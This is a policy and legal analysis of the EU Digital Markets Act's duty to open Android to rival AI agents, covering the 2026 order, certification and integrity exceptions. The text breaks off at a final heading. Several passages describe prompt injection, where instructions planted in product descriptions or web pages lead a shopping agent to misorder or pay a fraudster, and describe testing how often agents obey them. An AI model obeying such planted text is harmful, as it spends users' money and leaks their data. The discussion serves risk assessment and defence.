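# Opening Platforms to Rival AI Agents: Interoperability Law and the Vetting of Untrusted Agents

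## What platforms are asked to open, and what an AI agent does with the access

An interoperability mandate is a legal duty to let outside products use the same functions of a system as the owner's products. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates very large digital platforms to keep markets open to rivals, and it includes such a mandate for operating systems. The mandate applies to gatekeepers, companies the European Commission has designated because businesses must use their platforms to reach users. In July 2026 the Commission told Google, one of these gatekeepers, what the mandate requires for AI agents on Android, its phone operating system.

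An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user in other software. Google's agent, Gemini, can open a food delivery app on an Android phone, pick the usual dish and fill in the address. Google must give rival agents the means to do the same by August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an official explanation of the order. An agent with this access can also read private messages and spend money, so someone has to decide which agents are safe to let in. Google is an obvious candidate because it knows Android best, but its own agent competes with the ones it would be vetting.

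### What an operating system controls

An operating system is the software between a phone's hardware and its apps. It starts and stops programs, shares out memory and battery power, and controls the camera, the microphone, the files and the screen. Apps must go through it to use any of these, so whoever writes the operating system sets the terms for everyone else's software. A platform or operating system in that position is the host of the agents it must admit, whether or not its owner is legally a gatekeeper.

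Many of the host's terms exist to keep apps apart. Android runs every app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading or controlling other apps. Each app gets its own user number, much as each employee gets a separate account on an office computer, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks the app from acting outside that account. Android's *Application Sandbox* explains that an app lacks the privileges to read another app's data, or to dial the phone without permission. A malicious photo editor can therefore do rather little to a banking app on the same phone. Google adds that the individual protections are not invulnerable, which is why Android has several layers of them.

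A permission lets a sandboxed app reach a kind of restricted data, such as the contact list, or take a restricted action, such as recording audio. Android grants harmless permissions automatically when the user installs the app, and asks the user to allow or deny riskier ones. Some permissions go only to apps that carry the same digital signature as the operating system or the app that defined the permission, so users cannot grant them to other apps. Even before AI agents, Android judged which apps were fit to hold some powerful permissions, making access to text messages and call logs depend on whether the app met special criteria in the platform's policy.

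The Android order requires Google to open 11 features to rival AI agents. Some let an agent respond to a spoken wake word or a long press of the home button, and some let it learn about the user's situation from the screen, the sensors and data stored by apps. Others let it act inside other apps and change settings, and the rest concern the phone's computing power, including on-device AI models. The European Commission found that many of the key features are almost exclusively available to Google's Gemini on Android, which around 60% of European mobile users have. Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank in Brussels, adds that people generally carry one phone. A rival agent that cannot work properly on that phone therefore cannot reach its owner through another.

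### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers, and the user then acts on the answer. An AI agent differs from a chatbot in its independence, according to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2025), a study for a think tank project with support or input from Meta and Qualcomm, among others. After a first instruction, an agent can plan ahead and carry on without further prompting. It also keeps a memory from one task to the next and connects to outside apps and tools.

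The early agents they describe imitated a person. The agent captured the screen, identified what was on it, and clicked or typed as the user would. This is clumsy compared with using an application programming interface (API), a connection that a developer builds so that other programs can send requests directly to its software. But it has the large advantage that the agent can use an interface made for people, so nobody has to build anything for it first.

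Personal agents have since gone from prototypes to consumer products. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to those paying $20 and brought them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts its user connects. It can sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and Wallet, a feature for American users, completes purchases with the user's approval. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

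Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse, the company's AI agent, in the six weeks after its launch on 8 September. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that a quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. A smaller number used it weekly a few weeks after the launch, when internal data showed just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

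Muse reached that size without the help of the Android order, which somewhat weakens the claim that a rival needs the phone's deepest functions to serve anyone at all. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes it as running on a dedicated virtual computer with its own browser, and a browser is enough for many tasks. The mandate matters most where a browser is less useful, as when a task involves things that exist only inside the apps on someone's phone or depends on what is on the screen at that moment.

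The Android order opens two ways for an agent to act inside an app. With structured integration, the app's developer provides a list of tasks the agent can request, such as "send a message" or "create a note". With screen automation, which needs no such list, the agent reads the app's screen and imitates taps and typing. It does this in a separate virtual window while the user does something else on the phone. In the European Commission's example, the agent opens and reads a shopping list in the background, then orders each item in the supermarket's app.

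Screen automation fits poorly with a permission system in which each permission covers a specific resource, such as the microphone. Unless the host sets further limits, an agent that can see and tap the screen can do anything the apps it opens would let the user do. The sandbox still keeps the agent out of the supermarket app's files, but the agent can operate the app as the customer would.

### A small firm asks for screen automation

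A small firm, for example, might have a shopping agent as its only product. Its 2 million users each give the agent five tasks a day, for a total of 10 million. So far the agent has worked through shops' websites. Users keep asking for shops that have a good app but a poor website or none, and they want the agent to work from the list already on their phones. The firm therefore requests access to screen automation on a phone's operating system.

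Suppose the host grants access and a user tells the agent to order the week's groceries. The operating system opens the list app in a hidden window and passes the agent an image of it. The agent's language model, which probably runs on the firm's servers, reads "oat milk, 2" and picks the next step. The operating system then opens the supermarket's app and carries out the taps the model chooses, sending back a new image after each one. The agent searches for oat milk, compares the options, adds two cartons to the basket and moves to the next item on the list. After the last item, it reaches a payment page where the user's card is already saved.

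Most of these steps are harmless on their own, but the images may show more than the task requires, and the taps may reach more than it requires. The hidden window might display a home address or an order of prescription medicine, and all of it may travel to the firm's servers. The model might misread a 2 as a 12. It might also mistake an instruction that someone has planted in a product description for one from its user, an attack called prompt injection. Even for this small firm, with ten million tasks a day, a serious failure in one task in a million would affect ten people a day, and a failure in one in ten thousand would affect a thousand.

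### What each side stands to lose

Users face risks whether the host admits rival agents or excludes them. In *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, Bologa (2026) gives the example of moving a meeting. The agent may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply, so the user has authorised one more company to handle private information and act in their name. Experts also raised privacy concerns about Muse, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). But if the host excludes rivals, someone who distrusts the data practices of the phone's built-in agent has no alternative, and Bologa points out that a rival might collect less data or process it on the device.

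The business of an agent provider, the company that builds and operates the agent, depends almost entirely on access. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects this to bring in more per user than Meta's existing apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, according to Osmonbekov. Meta can wait for access. But if the small shopping firm depends on the same kind of fee, it might not survive a year in which the host's own agent can order from every app on the phone and the firm's agent cannot.

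The host risks its reputation. People may choose a phone because they trust its protections, and an outside agent that emptied bank accounts would damage that trust even though the host didn't write it. The host could also lose its own agent's lead over rivals. Google has warned that giving outside apps deep system permissions would bypass safety guardrails and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). It is now fighting the order in court (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

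The European Commission expects agents to benefit the developers of the apps they operate, by increasing use of those apps and making them easier to discover. That may well be right for a small ride-hailing app that few people would otherwise open. A supermarket has more reason to worry, because an agent that goes straight to the oat milk may bypass the offers, own-brand goods and loyalty scheme in its app. The supermarket also has to deal with the customer if the agent orders twelve cartons by mistake. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, conceded that adoption "will likely be uneven" among businesses wary of giving up their customer relationships.

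The host and the provider each know things that the other does not. The host knows how its system works and where an attacker would target it, and it has experience with its own agent. It also gains from every month that a rival is kept out. Bostoen and Krämer say the more immediate competition risk is that device makers will favour their own agents, for instance by giving competitors' agents worse interoperability. The provider knows its model, its error logs and what happens to the images on its servers. It has a reason to play the risk down, because checks and delays cost it money, while users, developers and the host would bear much of the loss from a bad order or a leaked password. It can do this in good faith, since a firm that has watched its agent fill millions of baskets correctly will tend to think that the agent is fine.

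Google's warning could be both self-serving and correct, so someone has to check whether it is true. Bologa accepts that incumbents gain from portraying openness as dangerous. She wants regulators to test such claims, which could end with them upholding the security objection. She would also have them look at the safeguards the incumbent applies to its own agent. A host that lets its own agent pay without asking the user has a weak case for calling the same conduct intolerable in a rival's agent.

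### Vetting, testing, certification and accreditation

Vetting is the broad term for any check on a program or its maker, before or after the program gets access. It includes looking up who owns the shopping firm, scanning the firm's app for known malware, and reading users' complaints six months after the host gave the app access.

Testing means running the agent on set tasks under controlled conditions and recording what it does. A tester might have the shopping agent fill 1,000 baskets, plant misleading text in some of the product pages, and count the wrong orders. Someone still has to decide how many wrong orders are acceptable. The sample is also small compared with real use, where an agent handling 10 million tasks a day completes 1,000 in about nine seconds.

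To certify a product, a certifier compares test results and other evidence with published criteria and formally states that the product meets them. Both Google and independent third parties are to act as certifiers for the most sensitive Android features, including screen automation. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, this gives Google back some of the discretion over rivals that an earlier draft of the order had denied it.

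Accreditation means that a higher body approves certifiers and supervises their work. Certifiers need this oversight if the firms they assess pay their fees, because the shopping firm and its competitors would rather hire a lenient certifier than a strict one. The lenient certifier would do good business until an accreditor withdrew its approval.

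## The duty to admit rivals and the exception for system integrity

Google's duty to admit rival agents to Android comes from Article 6(7) of the DMA. Lawmakers adopted it in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and it does not mention AI agents. Its integrity exception allows the gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system. How much vetting a host may demand of an agent depends largely on how broadly one reads that exception.

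### What Article 6(7) requires

Any provider of services or hardware can claim access, whatever its size or track record, so the small shopping firm and Meta both qualify. In March 2025 the European Commission told Apple that a gatekeeper may not choose which third parties benefit, or exclude particular apps or uses. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission reasoned that judging each applicant separately would bring back the case-by-case study of effects on competition that lawmakers had explicitly rejected.

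The duty covers only features that the gatekeeper's own services or hardware can use. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision* (2025), which describes one of the Apple decisions, the duty includes every such feature that the operating system controls or gives access to. So if Gemini can operate other apps, rivals must be able to do so too, but Google would not have had to invent screen automation just for them.

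Apple and the Commission disagree about how rivals may use a gatekeeper's features. Apple (2026), responding to the draft of the Android order, argued that Article 6(7) covers only uses that the gatekeeper itself pursues. The Commission had already rejected such limits in 2025. If Google used screen automation only for ordering food and booking rides, Apple's reading would let it deny the feature to an agent that fills in tax forms, while the Commission's would not. Apple's reading would confine rivals to uses Google had already adopted, which is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose of letting them innovate.

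Access must be free of charge, which rules out a fee for using the feature and may also rule out other obstacles. Wavesblog's *Biting into better interoperability* (2025), a competition researcher's reading of the Apple decisions, argues that access is hardly free if developers face burdensome procedures, opaque criteria and unjustified delays. For the shopping firm, three months of paperwork could cost more than a fee. The same reasoning raises the question of who should pay for compulsory security tests.

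Access must also be effective, which the Commission takes to mean as effective as the gatekeeper's own. The technical solution can differ, but the result may not be worse. According to Wavesblog, the Commission compares qualities including ease of use, set-up, data transmission speed and energy consumption. Small delays add up for an agent that works one screen at a time, and few people would stay with the slower of two agents even if both had screen automation. If a grocery order takes 40 steps, and the host's agent receives each new image in 0.2 seconds while the rival waits 2 seconds, the host's agent spends 8 seconds waiting and the rival spends 80.

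The integrity exception lets the gatekeeper take measures to protect its system. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Interoperability by Design or Denial* (2025) describes the exception as narrow, and the text does limit it to measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified by the gatekeeper.

Suppose a host fears that the shopping agent could use screen automation to switch off the phone's security settings. Refusing the agent would not be strictly necessary if the operating system could block its access to the settings app. Proportionality requires weighing the burden of a measure against the risk. A long audit might be reasonable for an agent that can operate every app on the phone, but much less so for one that only needs to respond to a wake word. Because the gatekeeper has to justify a restriction, it needs evidence of the danger before imposing one on the firm.

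The exception protects the integrity of the gatekeeper's operating system, virtual assistant, hardware and software features. It does not mention the user's money, privacy or purchases. An agent that pays a fraudster because of text planted on a web page has done serious harm, yet Android may still be working as Google designed it. This gap mattered less for headphones and smartwatches, the products for which the Commission first interpreted the exception.

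### The separate rule for outside apps and stores

Article 6(4) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to let users install apps and app stores from outside the official store. An agent provider may need this provision to distribute its app that way, and Article 6(7) to give the installed app access to the phone features it needs.

Article 6(4) has its own integrity exception with the same three conditions, and it also allows the gatekeeper to offer measures and settings that let users protect their security against outside apps. These too must be strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified, and they may not be default settings. A gatekeeper could therefore offer a switch that blocks every app from outside its store, as long as the switch is off by default.

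Article 6(7) contains no such permission, and since the two provisions are in the same article, the omission is unlikely to be an oversight. A host that wants to restrict an agent to protect the user's security has to argue that the restriction protects integrity or find support in another law.

### How the Commission read the exception in 2025

The Commission adopted two specification decisions on Apple on 19 March 2025. Such decisions are binding and spell out what a gatekeeper must do to meet a DMA duty, but they do not find a violation or impose a fine. One covers nine iPhone features for connected devices made by other companies. For example, only an Apple Watch could show iPhone notifications with images and let its wearer choose which apps' notifications appeared. Apple now has to offer the same to other watches. The other decision covers how developers request access to iPhone and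 iPad features.

Apple argued that opening the iPhone would endanger its users' security and privacy. In the decision on connected devices, the Commission replied that integrity is distinct from security and privacy. It cited the legislative record, which in its view shows that lawmakers considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but kept only integrity. It also rejected distrust as a justification. A gatekeeper may not restrict third parties merely because they are not the gatekeeper, since trust is a subjective judgement that outsiders cannot verify. Without verifiability, the Commission wrote, the gatekeeper keeps "broad discretion to abuse its power". *Apple's EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem 'integrity'* (Crofts, 2025) summed up the test as one of objective integrity.

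The argument about trust is the stronger of the two. A host could claim to distrust any competitor, and if that were enough, the duty to admit rivals would mean nothing. The argument from legislative history is weaker because "integrity" already has a meaning in computer security, namely protection against unauthorised changes. Someone who breaks out of an app's sandbox and alters system files has attacked both the security and the integrity of the phone. So even on the Commission's reading, a host can cite security evidence about the system itself, but it can no longer cite harms that leave the system intact, such as an agent sending pictures of someone's prescription to a server abroad.

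The certification rules in the Android order seem to give some of that freedom back. Wolters Kluwer sees a blatant contradiction with the Apple decisions, because some of the criteria concern the provider's reputation and so indirectly concern trust. It thinks the likelier explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than headphones. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. The provider has to show, for instance, that it has processes for monitoring how well its agent resists attack. An outsider can ask to see those processes and check whether anyone follows them, but cannot do the same with a bare statement that Google does not trust the firm. Much will depend on whether the certifier checks, and on how much a vague criterion leaves to its judgement.

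In practice, the duty can leave a small firm having to ask Apple for access. In its decision on Apple's request procedure, the Commission acknowledged that developers have to guess which features exist, may have to reveal confidential plans to a competitor, and must wait while that competitor decides. It accepted the procedure for existing features because Apple had not designed its systems for outside access, but it expects Apple to build access into new features from the start.

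The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* requires Apple to judge whether a request is eligible within 20 working days and present a project plan within 40. Development may take 6, 12 or 18 months depending on complexity, and the whole process may take no more than 24. If Apple refuses a request, it must give reasons and notify the Commission. The developer can then ask for an internal review, followed by conciliation by an independent expert. Apple pays for the conciliation if the developer is a small or medium-sized firm.

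A headphone maker may be able to tolerate a two-year wait, but by then an agent provider would probably have stopped selling the product for which the access was designed. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that supports the Commission in court against Apple, reports that developers still face uncertainty, delays and refusals despite the 2025 decision. The FSFE is not neutral, but its complaint matches the weaknesses that the Commission had identified in advance.

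### Japan lists security by name

Japan's lawmakers made the opposite choice about what a host may cite as a justification. The Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software passed in 2024 and took full effect on 18 December 2025. It prohibits Apple and Google from preventing other companies from using operating system functions with performance equivalent to what their own software gets. But it exempts measures necessary for cybersecurity, protecting users' information or protecting minors, among other aims, if the host could not easily achieve the aim by other means.

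If the shopping agent might send pictures of a prescription to its provider's servers, a host in Japan could cite the protection of users' information directly. In the EU, under the Commission's 2025 reading, the host would have to show a threat to the phone's integrity or leave the matter to data protection law.

The difference is real but smaller than the two lists suggest. A Japanese host still has to explain why it could not hide the pharmacy app from the agent instead of refusing the agent altogether. Because the wider list settles which harms count, the remaining dispute is whether a milder measure would prevent them. That seems a better question for agents, because much of the harm they can do falls on the user rather than the operating system.

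### Apple's court challenges

Apple has been challenging Article 6(7) in court since November 2023. It first contested its designation as a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system, arguing that the interoperability duty is disproportionate and violates its right to property under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the action on 8 July 2026 in *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026), without deciding whether Article 6(7) is lawful.

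The Court's reason was procedural. A company that challenges an EU decision can also challenge the general law behind it, but only if the decision rests on that law or has a direct legal connection with it. Apple's designation rested on Article 3, which sets the criteria for being a gatekeeper, whereas Article 6(7) defines what a gatekeeper must do once designated. Apple objected that this left it without an effective remedy unless it first broke the law. The Court answered that a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to examine its compliance measures and can challenge Article 6(7) in an action against any specification decision that follows, even if no one has found a violation.

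Apple had already brought such actions. MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reports that Apple is contesting both of the March 2025 decisions, in cases T-354/25 and T-359/25. According to Kirkwood's *Civil Society Role Grows in EU's DMA Case Against Apple* (2026), Apple repeats its fundamental rights argument in the case about the request procedure and adds that the Commission exceeded its powers and misapplied Article 6(7). On intellectual property, the Commission had said in the decision that none of its measures would let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code. FSFE's litigation tracker, *DMA*, lists this case as ongoing.

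So judges have yet to rule on whether Article 6(7) is valid, or on whether the Commission was right to interpret the exception as excluding security. Because the Android order is also a specification decision, Google's challenge to it could raise both questions. A challenge does not suspend an EU decision, so Google must keep preparing for August 2027 unless a court orders otherwise.

### Whether other EU laws forbid what the DMA requires

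Apple said in its response to the draft Android order that the DMA would force Google to break other EU laws. It named the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for hardware and software products, and the AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems. Apple said both laws require companies to reduce the openings that attackers could use, while the draft required Google to create new ones and stopped it from vetting who used them. It also said Google would have to hand its on-device AI models to developers with a record of ignoring safety. Citing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Apple argued that the draft reduced protection to asking for the user's consent, even though EU data law had deliberately moved away from relying on consent alone.

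Năsulea and Năsulea (2026), in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, a briefing for the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, go further and call the DMA and the CRA "structurally irreconcilable". They argue that a host that opens the microphone and the screen to every qualifying provider creates new points of attack, while one that grants only the minimum may fall short of equally effective access. They cite CrowdStrike, a reputable security company with deep access to Windows computers, whose faulty update in 2024 caused failures around the world. The comparison is loose, since screen automation does not put an agent in the core of the operating system, but it shows that a provider can pass every check and still cause failures for all its users at once.

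The Commission replies that the other laws continue to apply. Article 8 of the DMA supports this by requiring gatekeepers to comply with data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and product safety law when they carry out their DMA duties. Google therefore cannot defend an insecure interface by saying that the DMA made it build one.

Two duties contradict each other only if a company cannot satisfy both. The CRA requires makers to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces, in light of the risks they have assessed, but it does not prohibit interfaces. Google could give rivals an interface that provides only what Gemini needs, demand strong proof of identity from each agent and block agents from seeing banking apps. It could also make Gemini use the same interface, so that rivals' access would not be inferior. If the interface were still too dangerous, Google could withdraw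 the feature from Gemini, which would also end the duty to share it.

That last option satisfies every law but leaves users with less, and it is realistic. In 2024 Apple cited the DMA when it withheld iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, from users in the EU. The stronger version of Apple's complaint is therefore that meeting all the laws at once may delay features, weaken them or keep them out of Europe, which is a serious concern even if the laws don't contradict each other.

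Apple proposes a different way to satisfy all the laws. Rival agents would send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry them out and block anything harmful. This might well be safer than letting each rival operate the screen directly. But the trusted agent would belong to the host, so a rival could do only what its competitor's software could interpret and allowed. The arrangement would also fail the test of effectiveness unless it worked as well as the direct access that Gemini has.

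Năsulea and Năsulea also propose opening ordinary app-level access to everyone and reserving deep access for providers certified under the CRA. If that satisfies both laws, it undercuts their claim that the laws are irreconcilable. Three months later, the Commission similarly required certification for the most sensitive Android features. That requirement also answers part of Apple's objection that Google could not vet anyone. But the CRA alone would be a weak filter, because it lets the makers of most ordinary software assess their own compliance.

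Timing is a more concrete problem than contradiction. The CRA has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but its main security requirements do not apply until 11 December 2027. Google has to open most of the Android features by August 2027. For about four months, rival agents could be operating apps on people's phones before the law the Commission relies on for their security fully binds their makers. Products already on the market by December 2027 come under the main requirements only if their makers substantially modify them later. Agents change so often that most of them probably will be, but someone will have to decide which updates count as substantial modifications.

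The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing large-scale risks. They do not prohibit Google from letting other developers use a model on the phone, so Apple's claim of a direct conflict is weakest here. Apple does make a fair practical point that a provider should be able to cut off a developer who abuses the model.

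Data protection is a harder problem. The GDPR binds the agent provider as well as the host, so the shopping firm needs a legal basis for the data it collects and may collect only what the task requires. Năsulea and Năsulea cite a review which found that developers had asked for notification content, Wi-Fi history and full message histories. A shopping agent would struggle to justify collecting any of these. But screen images capture whatever is displayed. If a friend's message appears above the shopping list, the agent receives the friend's personal data without the friend's consent, and the user's consent does not cover it. The host could crop or blur what the agent sees, but the Commission's narrow reading of integrity leaves it unclear how far a host may insist on this to protect privacy, unless it can show that data protection law requires it.

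Article 8 allows the Commission to reopen a specification decision if the facts change materially or the measures prove ineffective. Năsulea and Năsulea therefore overstate the problem when they also object that an order written for today's assistants has no mechanism for revising access as agents become more autonomous. But reopening is optional, and the original proceedings took six months, whereas an agent can gain a new ability overnight through a single update.

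### Agents that belong to no gatekeeper's platform

The DMA required the Commission to review the whole law, including the list of services it covers, by 3 May 2026. In its submission, Apple asked the EU to repeal or completely overhaul Article 6(7), and to add a general proportionality test that would require the Commission to consider users' safety, security and privacy. That would bring the EU closer to the Japanese model. Such changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. In July 2026 the Commission based the Android order on the existing text.

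The review also bears on agents that people use without the phone maker's help. Designation covers particular services of a company, and FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) lists the gatekeepers as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI is not among them, so nobody can use Article 6(7) to demand access to its agents, although OpenAI can use it to demand access to Android for them. Năsulea and Năsulea criticise this asymmetry because some of the largest AI companies fall outside the law altogether.

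The DMA could still cover AI agents. Its list of services includes virtual assistants, which it defines as software that handles tasks or questions and, on that basis, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. This definition fits a shopping agent fairly well. The Commission can presume that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. An agent launched in September 2026 does not have three years of user figures, but the Commission can act earlier, after a market investigation, if it foresees that a company will soon hold an entrenched position.

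For now the asymmetry is defensible, because a supermarket can ignore a new agent and still reach its customers. It would become harder to defend if most shoppers ordered through one agent and its provider decided which supermarkets the agent could access.

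## The 2026 order opening Android to rival AI assistants

The Commission adopted the Android order on 16 July 2026, just under six months after opening proceedings. Google must open 11 features of the operating system to rival agents, free of charge and on phones from every manufacturer that uses Android. For five of those features, Google may first require proof that an agent meets certain conditions.

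### Why the Commission acted

The European Commission's main concern was distribution. Google can put Gemini in front of most European mobile users and reserves key functions for it. In the Commission's view, this makes Gemini "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices".

In economics, people "single-home" when they use only one platform of a given kind. Few people do this with food delivery apps, so a restaurant that one app drops can still reach many of its customers through another. But most people single-home with phones. Bruegel, citing 2023 work by the economist Fiona Scott Morton and colleagues, concludes that rivals need operating-system access equivalent to the gatekeeper's own, and that securing it requires regulation. It also prefers a duty set in advance to ordinary competition cases, which can take a decade to produce a remedy, while the main products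 in this market are a few months old.

Alba Ribera Martínez, the competition lawyer who wrote the Wolters Kluwer commentary, describes Gemini's work on Android as a loop. The user calls the agent, which gathers information about the situation, acts on it, and uses the phone's computing power throughout. A rival with a gap at any stage could not compete on merit, which explains why the order covers so many features. The shopping firm's agent might be better than Gemini at finding cheap oat milk, but few people would use it if they had to unlock the phone, open an app and type the request when they could call Gemini by name.

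Google disputes that Android was closed. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who head Android's security and privacy work, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, and that phone makers build outside agents more deeply into their devices after vetting them. Both points are fair, but they don't address the Commission's concern. A chatbot can do well inside a sandbox because it only has to answer, whereas an agent has to operate other apps. Partnerships leave the choice of agent to phone makers, and a firm with one product and 2 million users is unlikely to be their first choice.

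ITIF, a Washington think tank, objects in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that the Commission is promoting competition in AI services, a market "wholly distinct" from the operating system it designated. This describes the order accurately, but it is a weak objection because Article 6(7) exists to protect services and devices that depend on someone else's operating system without being part of it, such as headphones used with an iPhone or a shopping agent on Android.

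### The 11 features

The Commission sorts the features into four groups, which match the stages of Ribera Martínez's loop. Google may set eligibility conditions only for the restricted features.

| Stage | Open without certification | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Long press of the home button; always-on wake words | None |
| Learning the context | Ambient data | Centralised access to apps' data; context-aware intelligence |
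| Acting in apps and the system | None | Structured integration; screen automation; system integration |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models; the provider's own on-device models; background execution | None |

A wake word is a phrase that starts an agent. A small sound model on a dedicated chip monitors the microphone for it, even when the display is off. Providers will be able to register models for their own phrases. Google has an extra year to let several agents listen at once, so that someone could call one agent for shopping and another for translation. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a technology blog, says this "seems like madness", imagining a phone with four outside assistants and Gemini all listening. The order applies only to phones that already have the necessary chip.

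Three features give an agent information about the user's situation. Centralised access lets it search data stored on the phone in one place instead of app by app, but covers only what the app and the user have chosen to share. Context-aware intelligence adds the contents of the screen and readings such as location, and lets the agent use them to make unprompted suggestions. For instance, an agent could find a flight number in an email and display it when the user's partner asks about the flight in a message. Ambient data is the rawest of the three, a continuous stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers.

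Google may restrict every feature that lets an agent act. Structured integration, in which an app offers a list of tasks, extends to eight of Google's own apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages. Screen automation relies on Computer Control, an Android function that only Google's services could use until now. System integration covers settings such as display brightness, Bluetooth and "do not disturb".

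The last group of features attracts less attention but could matter a good deal for privacy. Gemini Nano, a family of small models that run on the phone, will perform as well for rivals as it does for Google's services. Rivals may also install their own models and run them in the background on Google's terms. The shopping firm could then use a small model on the phone to read the shopping list and send its servers the words "oat milk, 2" instead of a picture of the whole screen.

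If Google adds a function to any of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services. Google must do the technical work itself rather than leave it to Samsung or other phone makers. Phone makers may still choose which agent to preinstall and set as the default, and may charge for doing so. The order therefore doesn't guarantee rivals equal placement, but Google may not limit any function to the default agent.

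The April draft listed 13 features. Ribera Martínez finds 12 of them in the final text, while the Commission counts 11. She considers integration with Google's own services to have been kept under the name "features for access to resources", but the Commission uses that name for the whole last group and places access to Gmail and the other Google apps under structured integration. She counts proactive suggestions as gone, but they remain at least partly within context-aware intelligence. The Commission therefore seems to have merged two headings into others, and the lower count is a poor measure of what rivals get.

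### An application for screen automation

Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027, and outside companies and the Commission can comment on them. The final terms are due by 1 May, and Google must accept applications from that date. If the shopping firm wants screen automation, it would benefit from reading the draft closely, because the order's criteria are broad and the terms will set out what evidence counts.

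Those criteria are in paragraph 125 of the measures. According to Ribera Martínez, Google must make them transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. The applicant must show that its product is an AI assistant with "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously. An agent that can navigate an unfamiliar supermarket app probably meets that description, but a strict certifier might doubt that a product that only buys groceries qualifies. Services that do not use AI can request the same features through a separate procedure.

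The agent must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. A certifier could plant instructions in product descriptions and count how often the agent obeys, but someone would have to decide how low a rate is adequate. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who plants instructions on a page that 50,000 agents visit would succeed about 50 times.

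Other criteria apply to the firm, which must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have policies for monitoring its agent's resilience. A company the size of Meta has a department that writes such policies. The shopping firm may have two engineers who read the same security bulletins and fix the same bugs but write little down. It could fail for lack of documentation even if its agent is safer than the larger company's.

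Google may not add commercial requirements, such as a share of the shopping firm's sales. Under a parity rule, it also may not demand more of rivals than of its own service. The European Commission states this rule most clearly for ambient data, which rivals can access under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. For certification, it says only that the conditions must be non-discriminatory. That surely prevents Google from being harsher on the shopping firm than on OpenAI. The comparison with Gemini matters more, because a test that Gemini itself could not pass would burden only its competitors. The general requirement that rivals' access be as effective as Google's supports holding Gemini to the same standard, and the draft terms should show whether Google accepts that.

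The firm can apply to Google or to an outside certifier, which the order calls a trusted certification authority. Accounts of these certifiers conflict:

- The European Commission says that independent third parties will certify apps "along with Google".
- Ribera Martínez, citing paragraph 134, says that Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke any certification and appoints the body that hears appeals.
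- Kleidermacher and Liderman say that an app could get through the process at an outside certifier "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers".

Much of this is consistent if Google decides who may certify agents but has no say over each certificate. An outside certifier could then approve the shopping agent against Google's wishes, which Google would call a lack of oversight, but would still need Google's approval to stay in business. The accounts conflict on revocation, because Google's two executives ask to "retain" a power that, according to Ribera Martínez, the order already gives the company. Her account is more specific, since she cites a numbered paragraph, and it makes "without any oversight" look overstated.

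The certifier has four weeks from receiving the application to give an answer. If the firm applied on 1 May 2027, it would have an answer by 29 May, about nine weeks before Google's last date for opening the features. Apple's procedure allows about four weeks just to decide whether a request is eligible, before development starts. The speed helps a small firm, but four weeks is not long for testing an agent whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. The terms will also have to settle whether the four-week period pauses when the certifier asks for more documents. If it does, a reluctant certifier could delay its answer for months by repeatedly asking for them.

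Google must provide full documentation and technical help, and let developers test the features before release. Access is due with Android 18, by 1 August 2027, and concurrent wake words are due with Android 19, by 1 August 2028. Each user must still consent before an agent can use a feature. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified agent's access on evidence of severe and immediate harm to users.

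### What changed between April and July

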